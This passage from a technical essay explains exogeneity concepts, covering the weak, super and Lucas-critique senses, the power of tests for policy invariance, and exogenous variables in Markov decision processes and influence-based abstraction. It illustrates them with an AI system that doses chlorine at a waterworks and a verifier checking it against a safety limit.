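where $\pi$ is the response of the dosing rule to yesterday's by-product, and $e_t$ and $v_t$ are independent random disturbances. Somebody adds one extra unit of chlorine today. The by-product rises by 2 today, and if tomorrow's dose is back at its usual level, half of that, 1, remains tomorrow.

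But suppose the rule cuts the dose after a high reading, with $\pi = -0.2$. Tomorrow's dose is then 0.4 below its usual level, which removes 0.8 units of by-product and leaves an excess of only 0.2. In general, tomorrow's excess is $2 \times (0.5 + 2\pi)$, which equals 1 only if $\pi$ is zero. The coefficients 0.5 and 2 are still correct, and an analyst could estimate both without knowing the rule, so the dose is weakly exogenous for them. The forecast is wrong because it takes tomorrow's dose as given, when today's outcome helps determine it. In *Exogeneity*, a University of Oslo econometrics lecture, Nymoen (2014) states the general result that such multi-step formulas give the right effects as long as the outcome does not Granger-cause the input.

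A number of central banks routinely report forecasts that assume a particular path for their policy instruments, such as interest rates (Clark and McCracken, 2015, *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*). This is a reasonable way to estimate what would happen if a bank kept to the path regardless of events, but it predicts poorly when the bank intends to respond to them.

Feedback can also determine whether a system is stable. With $\pi = -0.9$, each day's excess is $0.5 - 1.8 = -1.3$ times the last, so an overdose leads to a larger underdose, then an even larger overdose. Nymoen uses the same kind of quantity to show that weak exogeneity depends on the parameters of interest. An input that is weakly exogenous for every coefficient in the outcome's equation is not weakly exogenous for the numbers that determine the whole system's stability, because those also depend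 on the input's equation. A model of the water alone therefore cannot show whether the system meets a safety specification that requires disturbances to die out.

### An AI system that reads past outcomes

Many AI systems use the results of their earlier outputs to choose the next one. Suppose the dosing system reads each day's illness report, and contamination can linger overnight. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore the weather and set the probability of illness today at 10%. If people fall ill today, the probability of illness tomorrow is 40% with a low dose and 20% with a high one. If nobody falls ill today, those probabilities are 2% and 1%.

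The correct forecast for tomorrow follows both the outcome and the system's response to it:

$$P(y_2) = \sum_{y_1} P(y_1) \sum_{a_2} P(a_2 \mid y_1)\, P(y_2 \mid a_2, y_1).$$

A forecaster who treats the doses as a timetable replaces $P(a_2 \mid y_1)$ with the overall frequency $P(a_2)$. This makes a considerable difference for two possible dosing rules:

| Dosing rule | Illness tomorrow, doses treated as a timetable | Illness tomorrow, dose and illness forecast jointly |
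|---|---|---|
| High after illness, otherwise low | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Low after illness, otherwise high | 3.2% | 4.9% |

With a limit of 4%, a verifier using the timetable forecast would reject the safe rule and certify the unsafe one. A system trained on the old operators' records might well learn the unsafe rule and reduce the dose after people fall ill, because chlorine looks mildly harmful in those records. The timetable has the right number of high doses in each case, but the forecast is wrong because it spreads them evenly over good and bad days.

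Weak exogeneity can hold for such a system even though strong exogeneity fails. If the system's choices depend only on recorded illness and on chance, an analyst can estimate the four illness probabilities from its log without modelling how it chooses. This is no longer true if the choices also depend on an unlogged factor that affects illness, such as a rain forecast. The log must also contain examples of each dose after both good and bad days. The first rule in the table never produces a low dose after illness, so its log is enough to forecast results under that rule but not under most others.

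The analyst can therefore leave out the origin of the outputs when estimating how the world responds to them. But to forecast over several steps, the verifier needs either a world model that includes the system's policy or a certificate that covers every policy the system might follow.

### Older meanings of exogeneity

Econometricians also use two older terms, which refer to the errors $e_t$ in the outcome's equation. By the usual definitions, which Pollock gives, an input is predetermined if it is uncorrelated with present and future errors, and strictly exogenous if it is also uncorrelated with past errors. The AI system's dose responds to yesterday's illness, and thus to yesterday's error, so it can be predetermined but not strictly exogenous.

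Feedback rules out both strict and strong exogeneity. But the older terms, such as strict exogeneity, describe an equation regardless of what the analyst wants to know. The faulty meter's readings are strictly exogenous in the regression with a slope of 1, provided the days are independent of each other, but they are not weakly exogenous for the effect of changing the target.

Many economists now use "weak exogeneity" for something close to predeterminedness. *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity* (Mikusheva and Sølvsten, 2023) uses it to mean that the error has an average of zero given present and past inputs, so the error can still influence future inputs. Anyone who cites weak exogeneity in a safety case has to specify which meaning they intend.

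Feedback can also bias least-squares estimates, even when the modern condition holds. Econometricians have long known about this bias but commonly assumed it was small. Mikusheva and Sølvsten show that it can be large when a regression has many inputs, even if the feedback lasts for only one period. To isolate the effect of one input, least squares removes the part of it that the other inputs can predict. This mixes values from different dates, so the adjusted input for one day can partly depend on the next day's input, which reflects the first day's error.

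Mikusheva and Sølvsten measured the problem by drawing regressions at random from US economic data covering 200 quarters. The typical bias in the direction of the feedback was half a standard deviation with 25 inputs and about one standard deviation with 50. An analyst who adds every logged variable to a regression to avoid omitting a common cause may therefore introduce a new bias, particularly if the log comes from an AI system that reacts to its own results. Their proposed estimator uses future values of the inputs to cancel the bias. In their simulations, it removed the bias completely without a consistent loss of precision.

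## Super exogeneity: whether a relation survives a change of policy

When an AI system takes over setting the chlorine dose, it replaces the rule that set the doses in the records. If the dose is weakly exogenous, an analyst can estimate how illness depends on dose and weather without modelling the old rule. But those estimates may no longer hold once the rule changes. Super exogeneity is the condition under which they still hold.

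### Invariance to a stated class of changes

As before, $\lambda_1$ stands for the parameters that describe how the outcome depends on the input, and $\lambda_2$ for the parameters of the process that sets the input. An input is super exogenous for the parameters of interest if it is weakly exogenous for them and $\lambda_1$ does not respond to a stated class $C$ of interventions on $\lambda_2$. Hendry and Santos write the second requirement as a derivative, which in this notation is

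$$\frac{\partial \lambda_1}{\partial \lambda_2'} = 0 \quad \text{for all } \lambda_2 \in C.$$

The definition needs the class $C$ because, as they remark, no process can be invariant to every possible change. Chlorine, for example, produces by-products only while there is organic matter left to react with. The ratio of 2 micrograms of by-product per milligram of chlorine might hold for any target within the usual range but fail at a dose high enough to use up the organic matter. The relation would then be invariant to moderate changes of target but not to extreme ones.

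Invariance is more than constancy. A relation may have stayed the same throughout the records only because nobody changed the policy during that time.

In 1993, Robert Engle and David Hendry gave four conditions for super exogeneity in a regression with normally distributed variables. Write $\gamma$ for the slope of the regression of $y$ on $z$, and $\beta$ for the number that links the average of $y$ to the average of $z$. As Hendry and Santos list them, the conditions are:

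- $\gamma$ is the same at all times;
- $\beta = \gamma$;
- the parameters of the regression do not respond to any intervention in $C$;
- the variance of the regression's errors is the same at all times.

The first two conditions together make $z$ weakly exogenous for a constant $\beta$, and the third adds invariance. The fourth is needed for the whole regression to be constant, but Hendry and Santos point out that the error variance can also change for reasons unrelated to exogeneity.

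The waterworks' faulty meter shows how the first condition can fail. There $\beta$ is 2 but the slope $\gamma$ is 1, because the pump's dose and the meter's errors both have a variance of 1. If the dose's variance is $V$, the slope is $2V/(V+1)$. A less steady pump, with a dose variance of 3, would raise the slope from 1 to 1.5 even though the chemistry is the same. With a perfect meter, the slope would be 2 however unsteady the pump was.

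### A jump in the intercept

A change in the target instead moves the regression's intercept, $(\beta-\gamma)\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $z$. Measure dose and by-product from their usual levels, so that $\mu$ is 0 and the equation for the faulty meter is simply $E(y \mid z) = z$. Then suppose the waterworks raises its target by 5 milligrams per litre, perhaps to disinfect the pipes after a repair. The intercept becomes $(2-1) \times 5 = 5$, and the equation becomes

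$$E(y \mid z) = 5 + z.$$

After the change, the recorded dose averages 5 above its old level and the by-product averages 10 above. An analyst using the old regression would have predicted a rise of 5 in the by-product. The slope is 1 both before and after the change, so checking the slope alone would not reveal the error.

In this example, super exogeneity fails because weak exogeneity does, and the error appears only when the mean of the input changes. Hendry and Santos list two other ways it can fail. The slope $\gamma$ may vary while $\beta$ is constant, as with the unsteady pump, or $\beta$ may change when the policy does. Economists have worried most about the second, because people can change their behavior in response to a new policy.

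### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists evaluated policies with large statistical models fitted to past data. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that such evaluations are unreliable. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) summarises his reasoning. People look ahead when they make decisions, so they change how they decide as soon as policy changes. A model of how people behaved under the old policy is then misleading about the new one.

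Linde (1999), in *Essays on the Effects of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, illustrates this with two equations:

$$x_t = B \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} E_t\, z_{t+j} + f_t, \qquad z_t = \phi z_{t-1} + v_t.$$

Here $z$ is a policy variable and $x$ is something that depends on its present value and on all the values people expect it to take in future. The terms $f_t$ and $v_t$ are random disturbances, and $\phi$ is the share of today's policy that carries over to the next period. People who know $\phi$ expect $z$ to be $\phi^j z_t$ after $j$ periods. Adding up these expectations gives

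$$x_t = \frac{B}{1-\phi}\, z_t + f_t.$$

If $B$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.5, an analyst who regresses $x$ on $z$ finds a coefficient of 2. If the government then makes its policy more persistent, raising $\phi$ to 0.8, the true coefficient becomes 5. People still respond to their expectations in the same way, so $B$ is unchanged, but the coefficient also depends on $\phi$, and the analyst's estimate of 2 is now less than half of the true effect.

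### When households stop filtering

The same thing can happen at the waterworks. Suppose many households filter their tap water because they know the operators use the low dose about half the time. The log includes rain, so the analyst estimates the effects of dosing correctly, and the verifier certifies an AI system that always uses the high dose, with a forecast of 3.0% illness. After some months of high doses, most households decide they no longer need their filters.

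| Illness after a high dose | Rainy days | Dry days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households filter as before | 5% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Most households have stopped | 9% | 2% | 5.5% |

Illness is now well above the 4% limit, although the model's probabilities were accurate for the old operators and the verifier's arithmetic was correct. Under the old operators, filtering was a habit, unrelated to the dose on a particular day. It affected only illness, so causal sufficiency allowed the modeller to leave it out.

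The mistake is easier to see in a graph with a variable for the dosing policy. Arrows lead from the policy to the dose, and from the policy through filtering to illness, so the policy is a common cause of dose and illness. The policy never varied in the records, so a model of them could leave it out and still be causally sufficient. Once the AI system takes over and the policy changes, a causally sufficient model has to include it.

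How far a new policy departs from the old one can therefore matter as much as how well it performs in the model. A system could, for example, use the high dose on rainy days and the low dose on dry ones. With the old filtering habits, illness would follow $0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 3.5\%$ of days. If the 4% limit applies to all days together, both this policy and a constant high dose pass, and the constant high dose ranks higher in the model. But the weather-based policy still uses the high dose on half of all days, so households that judge by how often the dose is high would have no reason to put their filters away. Illness would stay at 3.5%, compared with 5.5% under the constant high dose.

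Lubik and Surico mention a term for changes like this. Economists call a policy intervention "modest" if it is too small to alter people's behaviour noticeably. The dose at the waterworks may be super exogenous for the class of modest changes and not for a switch to high doses every day. (Machine-learning researchers study a related effect under the name of performative prediction, in which predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.)

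### Pearl's criticism

Pearl thinks super exogeneity is a simple idea that econometricians have made obscure. For years he asked them what they could conclude if told that a variable is super exogenous, and how they could determine from a complete model whether it is. Some replied that the concept no longer played any role in econometrics. Others said the 1983 article that introduced it was among the most important in the field, but that answering him would take volumes.

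His own answer is that super exogeneity amounts to

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x).$$

A modeller with a causal graph can check whether the equation holds by looking for open back-door paths, and an experimenter can test it by setting $x$. In the chlorine system, the equation holds within each kind of weather but fails if the log omits rain, since illness follows 4.2% of recorded high doses and 3.0% of imposed ones.

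Pearl also objects to defining exogeneity by the way parameters enter a model. He quotes a popular textbook by William Greene, which calls an input exogenous if the parameters of the conditional distribution do not appear in the marginal one. Pearl shows that for two yes-or-no variables, this depends on notation. The operators' log can serve as an example. One way to describe it is by four shares of all days:

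| | Illness | No illness |
|---|---|---|
| High dose | 2.1% | 47.9% |
| Low dose | 1.8% | 48.2% |

The illness rate after a high dose is $2.1/(2.1+47.9)$, and the share of high-dose days is $2.1+47.9$. Both use the same two parameters, so by the textbook's wording the dose is not exogenous. But an analyst can also describe the same log by the two illness rates and the share of high-dose days. The illness rates and the share then have no parameter in common, so the dose is exogenous.

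This is a stronger objection to the textbook than to the 1983 article, which requires only that some choice of parameters separates the two parts, as the second description does. Pearl's example also supports the broader complaint that such a split cannot show that one variable affects the other, because any joint distribution of two variables can be split this way. Any causal content in super exogeneity must come from the parameters of interest and the class of interventions, and Pearl finds the literature vague about both.

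He proposes defining exogeneity for a quantity instead of a list of parameters, so that it no longer depends on notation. An input is exogenous for a quantity if any two models with the same conditional probabilities give that quantity the same value. By this definition, dose is exogenous for the odds ratio of illness between high and low doses, but not for the overall illness rate.

Pearl's equation leaves open whether setting $x$ means setting the dose on a single day or on every day. If it means a single day, the equation holds within each kind of weather, and an experiment would confirm it. If an experimenter had imposed the high dose on a few random days while the operators were in charge, illness would have followed 5% of the rainy ones and 1% of the dry ones, as in the records. But if the system imposes the high dose every day, the rates are 9% and 2%. Even an experiment that chose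 each day's dose by coin toss would not have revealed this, because half of all days would still have had a high dose and households would have gone on filtering.

Pearl describes holding $x$ constant as the extreme case of changing the process that generates it. If $x$ means the dose on every day from now on, $do(x)$ includes the households' response, and the equation correctly fails. So his reduction works if the modeller chooses the right intervention. The econometricians' definition has the advantage that the modeller must state which changes of policy the relation is supposed to survive. It provides no method for finding out whether the relation survives them, so economists have relied on statistical tests for that.

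### The first verdict on the critique

The tests use past changes of policy. If the equation for the policy variable changed and the equation for the outcome stayed the same, the Lucas critique does not apply to that relation and that change. In Lindé's two equations, this would mean that $\phi$ changed and the coefficient on $z$ did not. Other combinations are inconclusive. For example, if both equations changed, something other than the policy may have changed the outcome equation.

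For a long time the empirical results went against the Lucas critique. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found almost no empirical evidence for the critique. Tests of super exogeneity had refuted it for many economic relations, and Ericsson and Irons added another example, the demand for money in the UK. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) combined the results of earlier studies statistically. Some seemed to support Lucas, but that support disappeared once the analysis discounted models with a questionable specification.

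Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, offers an explanation for this. Economies go through sudden, unforeseen shifts, after which simple rules, such as expecting next quarter's inflation to equal this quarter's, often forecast better than models based on the true causes. Sensible people may therefore adopt such rules. The forecasts change when policy does, but the rules usually stay the same, so the relation between past data and behaviour survives.

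This argument is less reassuring for someone who has to certify a new policy. Suppose each household follows a fixed rule and stops filtering after thirty high doses in a row. A model that includes the last thirty doses could then be invariant to any dosing policy, as Hendry's argument suggests. But nobody could estimate it from the operators' log. If the operators chose the high dose on half of all days, independently from one day to the next, the probability that any given thirty days all had high doses is about one in a billion. The log would almost certainly not show how households respond to such a run, which the analyst would need to know to certify a policy that produces one.

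### Testing the tests on simulated economies

Another explanation for the lack of evidence is that the tests rarely detect the effect even when it exists. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a false assumption. Economists can measure power by simulating an economy in which they know the critique applies.

Lindé did this with a standard model of the US economy. The people in it plan ahead, so a new policy changes their behaviour. The central bank follows a rule for the growth of the money supply. Lindé estimated this rule separately for three chairmen of the Federal Reserve, Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan, and for the whole period from 1960 to 1997. In each simulation, the bank switches from one rule to another without warning, halfway through 100 years of annual data. Lindé then tested the equations for the bank's rule and the public's demand for money to see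 whether each had changed.

The table gives the share of simulations in which the test missed the change in money demand, out of those in which it detected the new policy. The test uses the usual 5% significance level.

| Change of policy | Missed with 100 years of data | Missed with 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Burns to Greenspan | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Burns to Volcker | 40% | 9% |
| Volcker to Burns | 93% | 82% |
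| Whole-period rule to Volcker | 95% | 92% |

The power of the test thus depends heavily on the policies involved, and even on their order. It also depends on which relation the economist examines. With a consumption equation instead of money demand, the test missed 94% of the switches from Burns to Volcker. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, the published version of this work, Lindé (2001) concludes that the test cannot detect the relevance of the critique in small samples.

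One weakness of the experiment is that Lindé fitted simplified equations of the kind economists normally use, which differ from the exact relations in the model. Lindé accepts that this may have influenced the results. But economists who study real data don't know the exact relations, so the same problem can affect their tests.

Lubik and Surico found a more specific fault by simulating a central bank that starts to respond much more strongly to inflation, as the Federal Reserve did around 1980. In the bank's rule, the long-run response of the interest rate to each percentage point of inflation rises from 0.4 points to 1.5. They generated 20,000 pairs of data sets, with 82 quarters before the change and 61 after it, to match the US records that economists usually study. Then they fitted equations that predict output, inflation and the interest rate from past values of all three, and tested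 whether each equation had changed.

| Equation | Standard test detects the change | Test corrected for unequal noise detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| Interest rate | 91% | 94% |

Lubik and Surico set the tests to give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. For output, the tests detected a real change less often than that. The test of super exogeneity, which checks output and inflation only in simulations where the interest-rate equation has visibly changed, did no better, detecting the change 2% of the time for output and 9% for inflation.

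The standard test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, fails because the new policy also makes the economy calmer. The typical size of the unexplained movements in inflation, or noise, fell from 1.55 to 0.65 percentage points. The test measures how much worse one equation fits both periods than two separate equations do, and compares the difference with the average noise in the two periods. The greater noise before the change raises that average, which makes the difference look unimportant. The corrected test first rescales the data from each period by that period's own noise.

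More data helped in only one of the two equations. With 150 quarters in each period, the corrected test detected the change in the inflation equation 78% of the time, but the change in the output equation only 12% of the time. Lubik and Surico suggest that the policy may have had little effect on the output equation. Smaller changes of policy were also harder to detect. When the response to inflation rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the corrected test detected the change in the inflation equation 23% of the time.

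The correction also made a difference in real US data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no change in the equations for output and inflation. The corrected test found changes in both, and in the equation for the interest rate. Lubik and Surico date the changes to 1980 for the interest rate, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. They conclude that the Lucas critique is relevant after all.

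By Lindé's reasoning, though, a change in both policy and outcomes does not prove that one caused the other, and many economists have argued that the US economy became calmer after 1980 because it happened to suffer smaller shocks. Lubik and Surico therefore simulated that explanation as well. Smaller shocks made their model economy calmer but did not reproduce the large fall in the persistence of inflation seen in the US data. The new policy reproduced both changes. This is reasonable evidence for Lucas in one important case, though it depends on their model of the economy. It also shows that the earlier studies supported their conclusion less strongly than one would expect from so many studies, since many of them used tests with the same fault.

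### Changes that leave the averages alone

Whether a test detects a change also depends on the kind of change. Hendry simulated two variables that each depend on the previous values of both. Three of the four coefficients changed sign halfway through the 120 observations. Even a test that was given the date of the change detected it less than 25% of the time. An economist who fitted one model to all the data would have given bad policy advice, because the estimated effects of a policy sometimes matched the old regime and sometimes the new one.

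The reason is that the long-run averages of the variables stayed the same. Take a single variable with

$$x_t = 1 + 0.5\,x_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where the disturbances $e_t$ have a standard deviation of 0.01. Its long-run average is $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. If the equation changes to $x_t = 0.2 + 0.9\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, both parameters are very different, but the average is still $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$. The old equation's forecasts are still right on average, because $x$ stays close to 2 and both equations predict 2 when the last value was 2. But if only the intercept changes, from 1 to 1.05, the average rises to 2.1. That is ten times the standard deviation of the disturbances, so the data soon look clearly wrong.

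Hendry and Santos showed this contrast by simulating 1,000 data sets of 100 observations each, in which the process changed after the 75th. In one version, they changed every coefficient and moved the intercepts by at least 100 standard deviations of the disturbances, but kept the long-run averages the same. A standard test at the 1% significance level detected this change less than 13% of the time. In another version, they moved only the intercepts, by 5 standard deviations, and the test detected the shift almost every time, even if it lasted a single period.

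They built a new test around the changes that are easy to detect. It works in two steps:

1. Fit an equation for the input alone, and add a separate indicator for each observation, which allows that observation to depart from the equation. Since there are as many indicators as observations, the program adds them in batches. It keeps those that are statistically significant, which mark the dates when the input behaved unusually.
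2. Add the retained indicators to the equation for the outcome, and test whether they improve it.

If the input is super exogenous, its unusual values affect the outcome only through the ordinary relation, and the indicators add nothing. In the example with the faulty meter, the indicators would detect the jump in the intercept from 0 to 5. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance when the policy changed. Earlier tests, including one by Engle and Hendry, modelled changes in the input in other ways. Hendry and Santos report that *On the power of tests for superexogeneity and structural invariance* (Psaradakis and Sola, 1996) found that such tests have relatively low power.

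The new test's power depends on the size of the shift and on the gap between $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Hendry and Santos simulated 300 observations with $\gamma = 2$ and shifted the mean of the input for the last 50.

| Shift in the mean of the input, in standard deviations | Detected if $\beta = 1$ | Detected if $\beta = 1.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 3 | 100% | 65% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% |

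With 100 observations, 20 of them after the shift, and a stricter significance level, the test detected a shift of two standard deviations only 10% of the time, even when $\beta$ was 1.

Hendry and Santos then applied the test to UK money demand from 1964 to 1989, the subject Ericsson and Irons had used against Lucas. The first step found ten unusual dates in the equations for spending, inflation and interest rates, and adding them to the money demand equation did not significantly improve it. With a looser criterion, the first step kept 37 dates, and the test narrowly rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level. Hendry and Santos see this as minimal evidence against it. But they had only 104 quarterly observations, and in their simulations the test often missed moderate violations in samples of that size.

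### Before and after the AI system takes over

All these tests need records from before and after a change of policy. The waterworks operators followed one habit throughout their 10,000 days, so no test can show from their log whether the relation between dose and illness would survive a different policy. Records from other cities that changed their dosing could help, if households there behave the same way. Otherwise, the verifier has to assume that the relation is invariant, or certify only policies close enough to the old one that households are unlikely to react.

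Conditions for a test improve once the AI system is in charge, because switching to high doses every day changes the average dose, and tests detect that kind of change most easily. But illness is rare. Even if every household that was going to stop filtering did so at once, a monitor would need about a year of daily data to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the true rate of 5.5% from the forecast of 3.0% at the 5% significance level. By then, people would have fallen ill on about nine more days than the certificate implied. Detection would take longer still if households gave up their filters gradually. The waterworks could notice the problem sooner by tracking sales of replacement filters, but only if somebody had already thought that the policy might affect illness through filtering.

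## Leaving variables out of models used to choose actions

An AI system that sets the chlorine dose every day makes a series of decisions, each of which can change the conditions for the next. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the system chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and of a reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, which in a safety problem can mean the lowest expected harm.

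Which variables the model can omit depends on how the omitted part of the world responds to the system. The weather does not respond. Other machines may respond according to fixed rules, and people may change their habits once they know the system is in charge.

### Variables that no action can affect

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call a part $x$ of the state exogenous if the transition probabilities split into two factors:

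$$P(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\,P(e' \mid e, x, a).$$

The primes mark the next step, and $e$ is the rest of the state. The exogenous part may influence the rest, but neither the rest nor the action influences it. (Economists use the word differently. The dose can be weakly exogenous for the probabilities of illness, but here it is the action itself.)

Suppose the reward is also a sum, $r_{exo}(x) + r_{end}(e,x,a)$. Dietterich and colleagues proved that the highest expected total reward over any number of remaining steps then splits in the same way,

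$$V(e,x) = V_{exo}(x) + V_{end}(e,x),$$

and that any policy that is best for $r_{end}$ alone is best for the whole problem. The proof works backwards from the last step, where $r_{exo}(x)$ is the same for every action and so cannot affect which action is best. One step earlier, the expected value of the next exogenous reward depends only on $P(x' \mid x)$, which is also the same for every action. Repeating the argument covers any number of steps.

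They wanted to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error. In a mobile phone network, the number of customers with a poor connection depends heavily on news events and traffic accidents, so an algorithm needs many trials to detect the effect of its own settings. Removing the exogenous reward often reduces the number of trials. But if the two rewards tend to offset each other, their sum can vary less than the endogenous reward alone, and removing the exogenous reward then slows learning.

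Checking a policy against a safety limit requires predicting the level of harm, whereas finding the best policy only requires ranking the options. Suppose a stomach virus that spreads from person to person causes 2 cases of illness per 100 days. Tap water causes another 3 if the system always uses the high dose, or 6 if it always uses the low one. A model without the virus still ranks the doses correctly, because the virus adds 2 cases under either dose. But if the limit is 4 cases per 100 days from all causes, a verifier using this model would certify the high dose, and the city would have 5 cases. Dropping the exogenous reward preserves the ranking of policies and the differences between them, but it changes the predicted level of harm by $V_{exo}$.

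The missing term is fairly easy to supply because no action affects the virus, so ordinary records are enough to forecast it, whatever policy was in force when they were made. Limiting the expected number of cases relative to doing nothing would avoid the problem, because the term cancels. This limit is similar to a form of specification in Ammann's thesis.

Harms are not always additive, though. If the hospital must not run out of beds, a few cases from tap water matter much more during an outbreak of the virus. The reward is then no longer a sum, and the best dose may depend on how far the virus has spread.

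Dropping an exogenous reward is also different from dropping the exogenous variable, which still appears in $V_{end}(e,x)$. Suppose the by-products of a high dose do as much harm as 2 cases of illness per 100 days. The high dose prevents 5 cases per 100 rainy days but only 1 per 100 dry days, so it reduces total harm only when it rains. A system that observes rain can use the high dose only on rainy days, for an average harm of 4.5. The best policy that ignores the weather always uses the high dose, for an average harm of 5.

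*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work, including that of Dietterich and colleagues, for filtering out exogenous states and so producing worse policies. This is a fair objection to a planner who stops observing an exogenous variable such as rain, but the theorem keeps rain in the model. For cases with too many exogenous variables to keep, *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (2019) treats the choice of which to keep as an optimisation problem.

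### Finding and using exogenous variables

Developers may not know in advance which variables are exogenous. Dietterich and colleagues search data for variables $x$ whose present value is known to predict the next value almost as well as the present value, the action and the rest of the state together. They measure the added information with conditional mutual information, which can be misleadingly low if the old policy chose its actions almost entirely based on $x$. The same measure had this problem with nearly complete Markov blankets.

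*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) assumes a stricter kind of exogenous variable, which affects neither the reward nor the rest of the state. If only three of twenty yes-or-no variables are endogenous, the system needs to distinguish only eight states instead of about a million. The paper's algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy without being given the list of endogenous variables. The number of trials it needs depends mainly on the number of states it needs to distinguish, and grows only with the logarithm of the total number of variables.

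The algorithm collects variables that actions demonstrably affect until it has enough of them to explore the relevant states. It does not prove that the remaining variables are exogenous. Efroni and colleagues point out that certifying this can take an impractical amount of data if an action has only a small effect on a variable, or affects it only in a state that the system rarely reaches. The algorithm's approach is sufficient for a good policy, but not for a safety case that relies on the system being unable to affect some variable.

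Efroni and colleagues also warn that if a policy reacts to exogenous variables, those variables become correlated with the rest of the state. In the chlorine log, for example, the dose correlates strongly with rain but cannot affect it.

If developers know that a process is exogenous, they can use records of it to evaluate untried policies. Suppose the waterworks starts a week with 5 drums of chlorine, orders 3 and needs 6 because of the weather, which leaves 2. If it had ordered 5, it would have had 4 left. The record of that week's demand is enough to calculate the result of any order. Liang and colleagues prove that in such problems a system can learn by always choosing what currently looks best, without experimenting. For systems with a finite number of states, the total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss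 per round shrinks towards zero.

For this to work, the system must know exactly how its actions and the exogenous process together determine the next state and the reward. If either rule is unknown, Liang and colleagues show that learning without experiments can fail, with a loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Demand must also not depend on the system's choices. If neighbouring towns asked to borrow chlorine whenever they heard that stocks were high, the record of demand would no longer apply to a different ordering policy.

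### Replacing the rest of the world by its influence

Much of what surrounds a system responds to it, even if only indirectly. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) shows how a modeller can leave such things out without loss. In its example, a waiter may not need to know how the cook prepares a dish but needs to know how long it will take.

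Their method, influence-based abstraction, keeps a set of local variables and omits the rest. Every variable that directly affects the system's observations or its reward must be local. The influence sources are the omitted variables with an arrow straight into a local variable, including other agents' actions. The other omitted variables can affect the local variables only through these sources.

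The small model therefore needs probabilities for the influence sources $u_t$ at each step, and its only evidence about them is local history. The modeller looks for a part of that history, $d_t$, that d-separates the sources from the rest of it, so that remembering more would not improve the prediction. The influence is the distribution $I(u_t \mid d_t)$, and the local variables $l_t$ follow

$$P(l_{t+1} \mid l_t, d_t, a_t) = \sum_{u_t} P(l_{t+1} \mid l_t, a_t, u_t)\, I(u_t \mid d_t).$$

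This is marginalising with weights that depend on what has happened so far. In the chlorine system, the modeller averaged over rain using fixed weights of one half each.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best policy in the small model achieves the same expected reward as the best policy in the full one. The value of a policy depends only on the rewards and observations that can follow each history. They show that both models give these the same probabilities at every step, then work backwards from the last step to show that the values are equal. The influence is the same for every policy the system might adopt, so the modeller has to compute it only once.

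The method is lossless only with respect to the reward in the model. If a traffic controller's reward is the speed of cars at its own junction, a model of that junction is enough to find the best policy, even if that policy works by pushing queues into the next street. A safety specification that covers the next street would make the queues there local variables.

### A junction without its neighbours

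Suppose cars reach one lane of a junction from a neighbouring junction, and the model omits the neighbour's traffic light. In each ten-second step, a car arrives with probability 60% if that light is green and 10% if it is red. The light keeps its colour from one step to the next with probability 80%.

Before anybody has watched the lane, both colours are equally likely and the probability of a car is 35%. If a car arrives, the probability that the light was green is $0.30/0.35 = 85.7\%$. The light may then change, so the probability that it is green in the next step is $0.857 \times 0.8 + 0.143 \times 0.2 = 71.4\%$. The probability of another car is $0.714 \times 0.6 + 0.286 \times 0.1 = 46\%$. The same calculation works for other histories:

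| What the lane has shown | Neighbour's light green in the next step | Car in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| A car | 71% | 46% |
| No car | 38% | 29% |
| Two cars in a row | 76% | 48% |

A model that used 35% at every step would be right on average but would underestimate how often cars arrive in bunches. It would give a 4.3% probability of three cars in the first three steps, but the true probability is 7.7%. The difference matters if the safety specification limits how often the queue blocks a fire station.

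In *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) applied the method to single junctions in a simulated grid of 25. The influence sources recorded whether a car was entering on each of four lanes, and a neural network predicted them from 37 yes-or-no variables describing where cars were on those lanes. A controller trained with the small simulator took about a third as long to train as one trained in the full grid, and performed as well there.

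Suau and colleagues deliberately left the junction's own traffic lights out of the network's inputs. Early in training, the controller acts at random and long queues form. Each time a light turns green, the queue moves up, and three steps later a new car appears at the edge of the local area. A network with the lights as input could learn this pattern, and its predictions would go wrong once a better controller had cleared the queues. Suau and colleagues prove that a predictor stays valid across policies if its inputs form a d-separating set and every policy uses only local information. A controller with a live feed from the neighbour's light would violate the second condition, because its choices would carry information about the neighbour, just as the operators' doses carried information about rain.

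### The cost of computing the influence

In the junction example, a single number, the probability that the neighbour's light is green, summarises the whole history of the lane. Most problems do not simplify this much. In one of Oliehoek and colleagues' examples, a rover explores a planet, and a satellite may send it a route plan. The rover's model can leave out the satellite's battery and observations, and needs only the probability that a plan will arrive in the next step if none has arrived so far.

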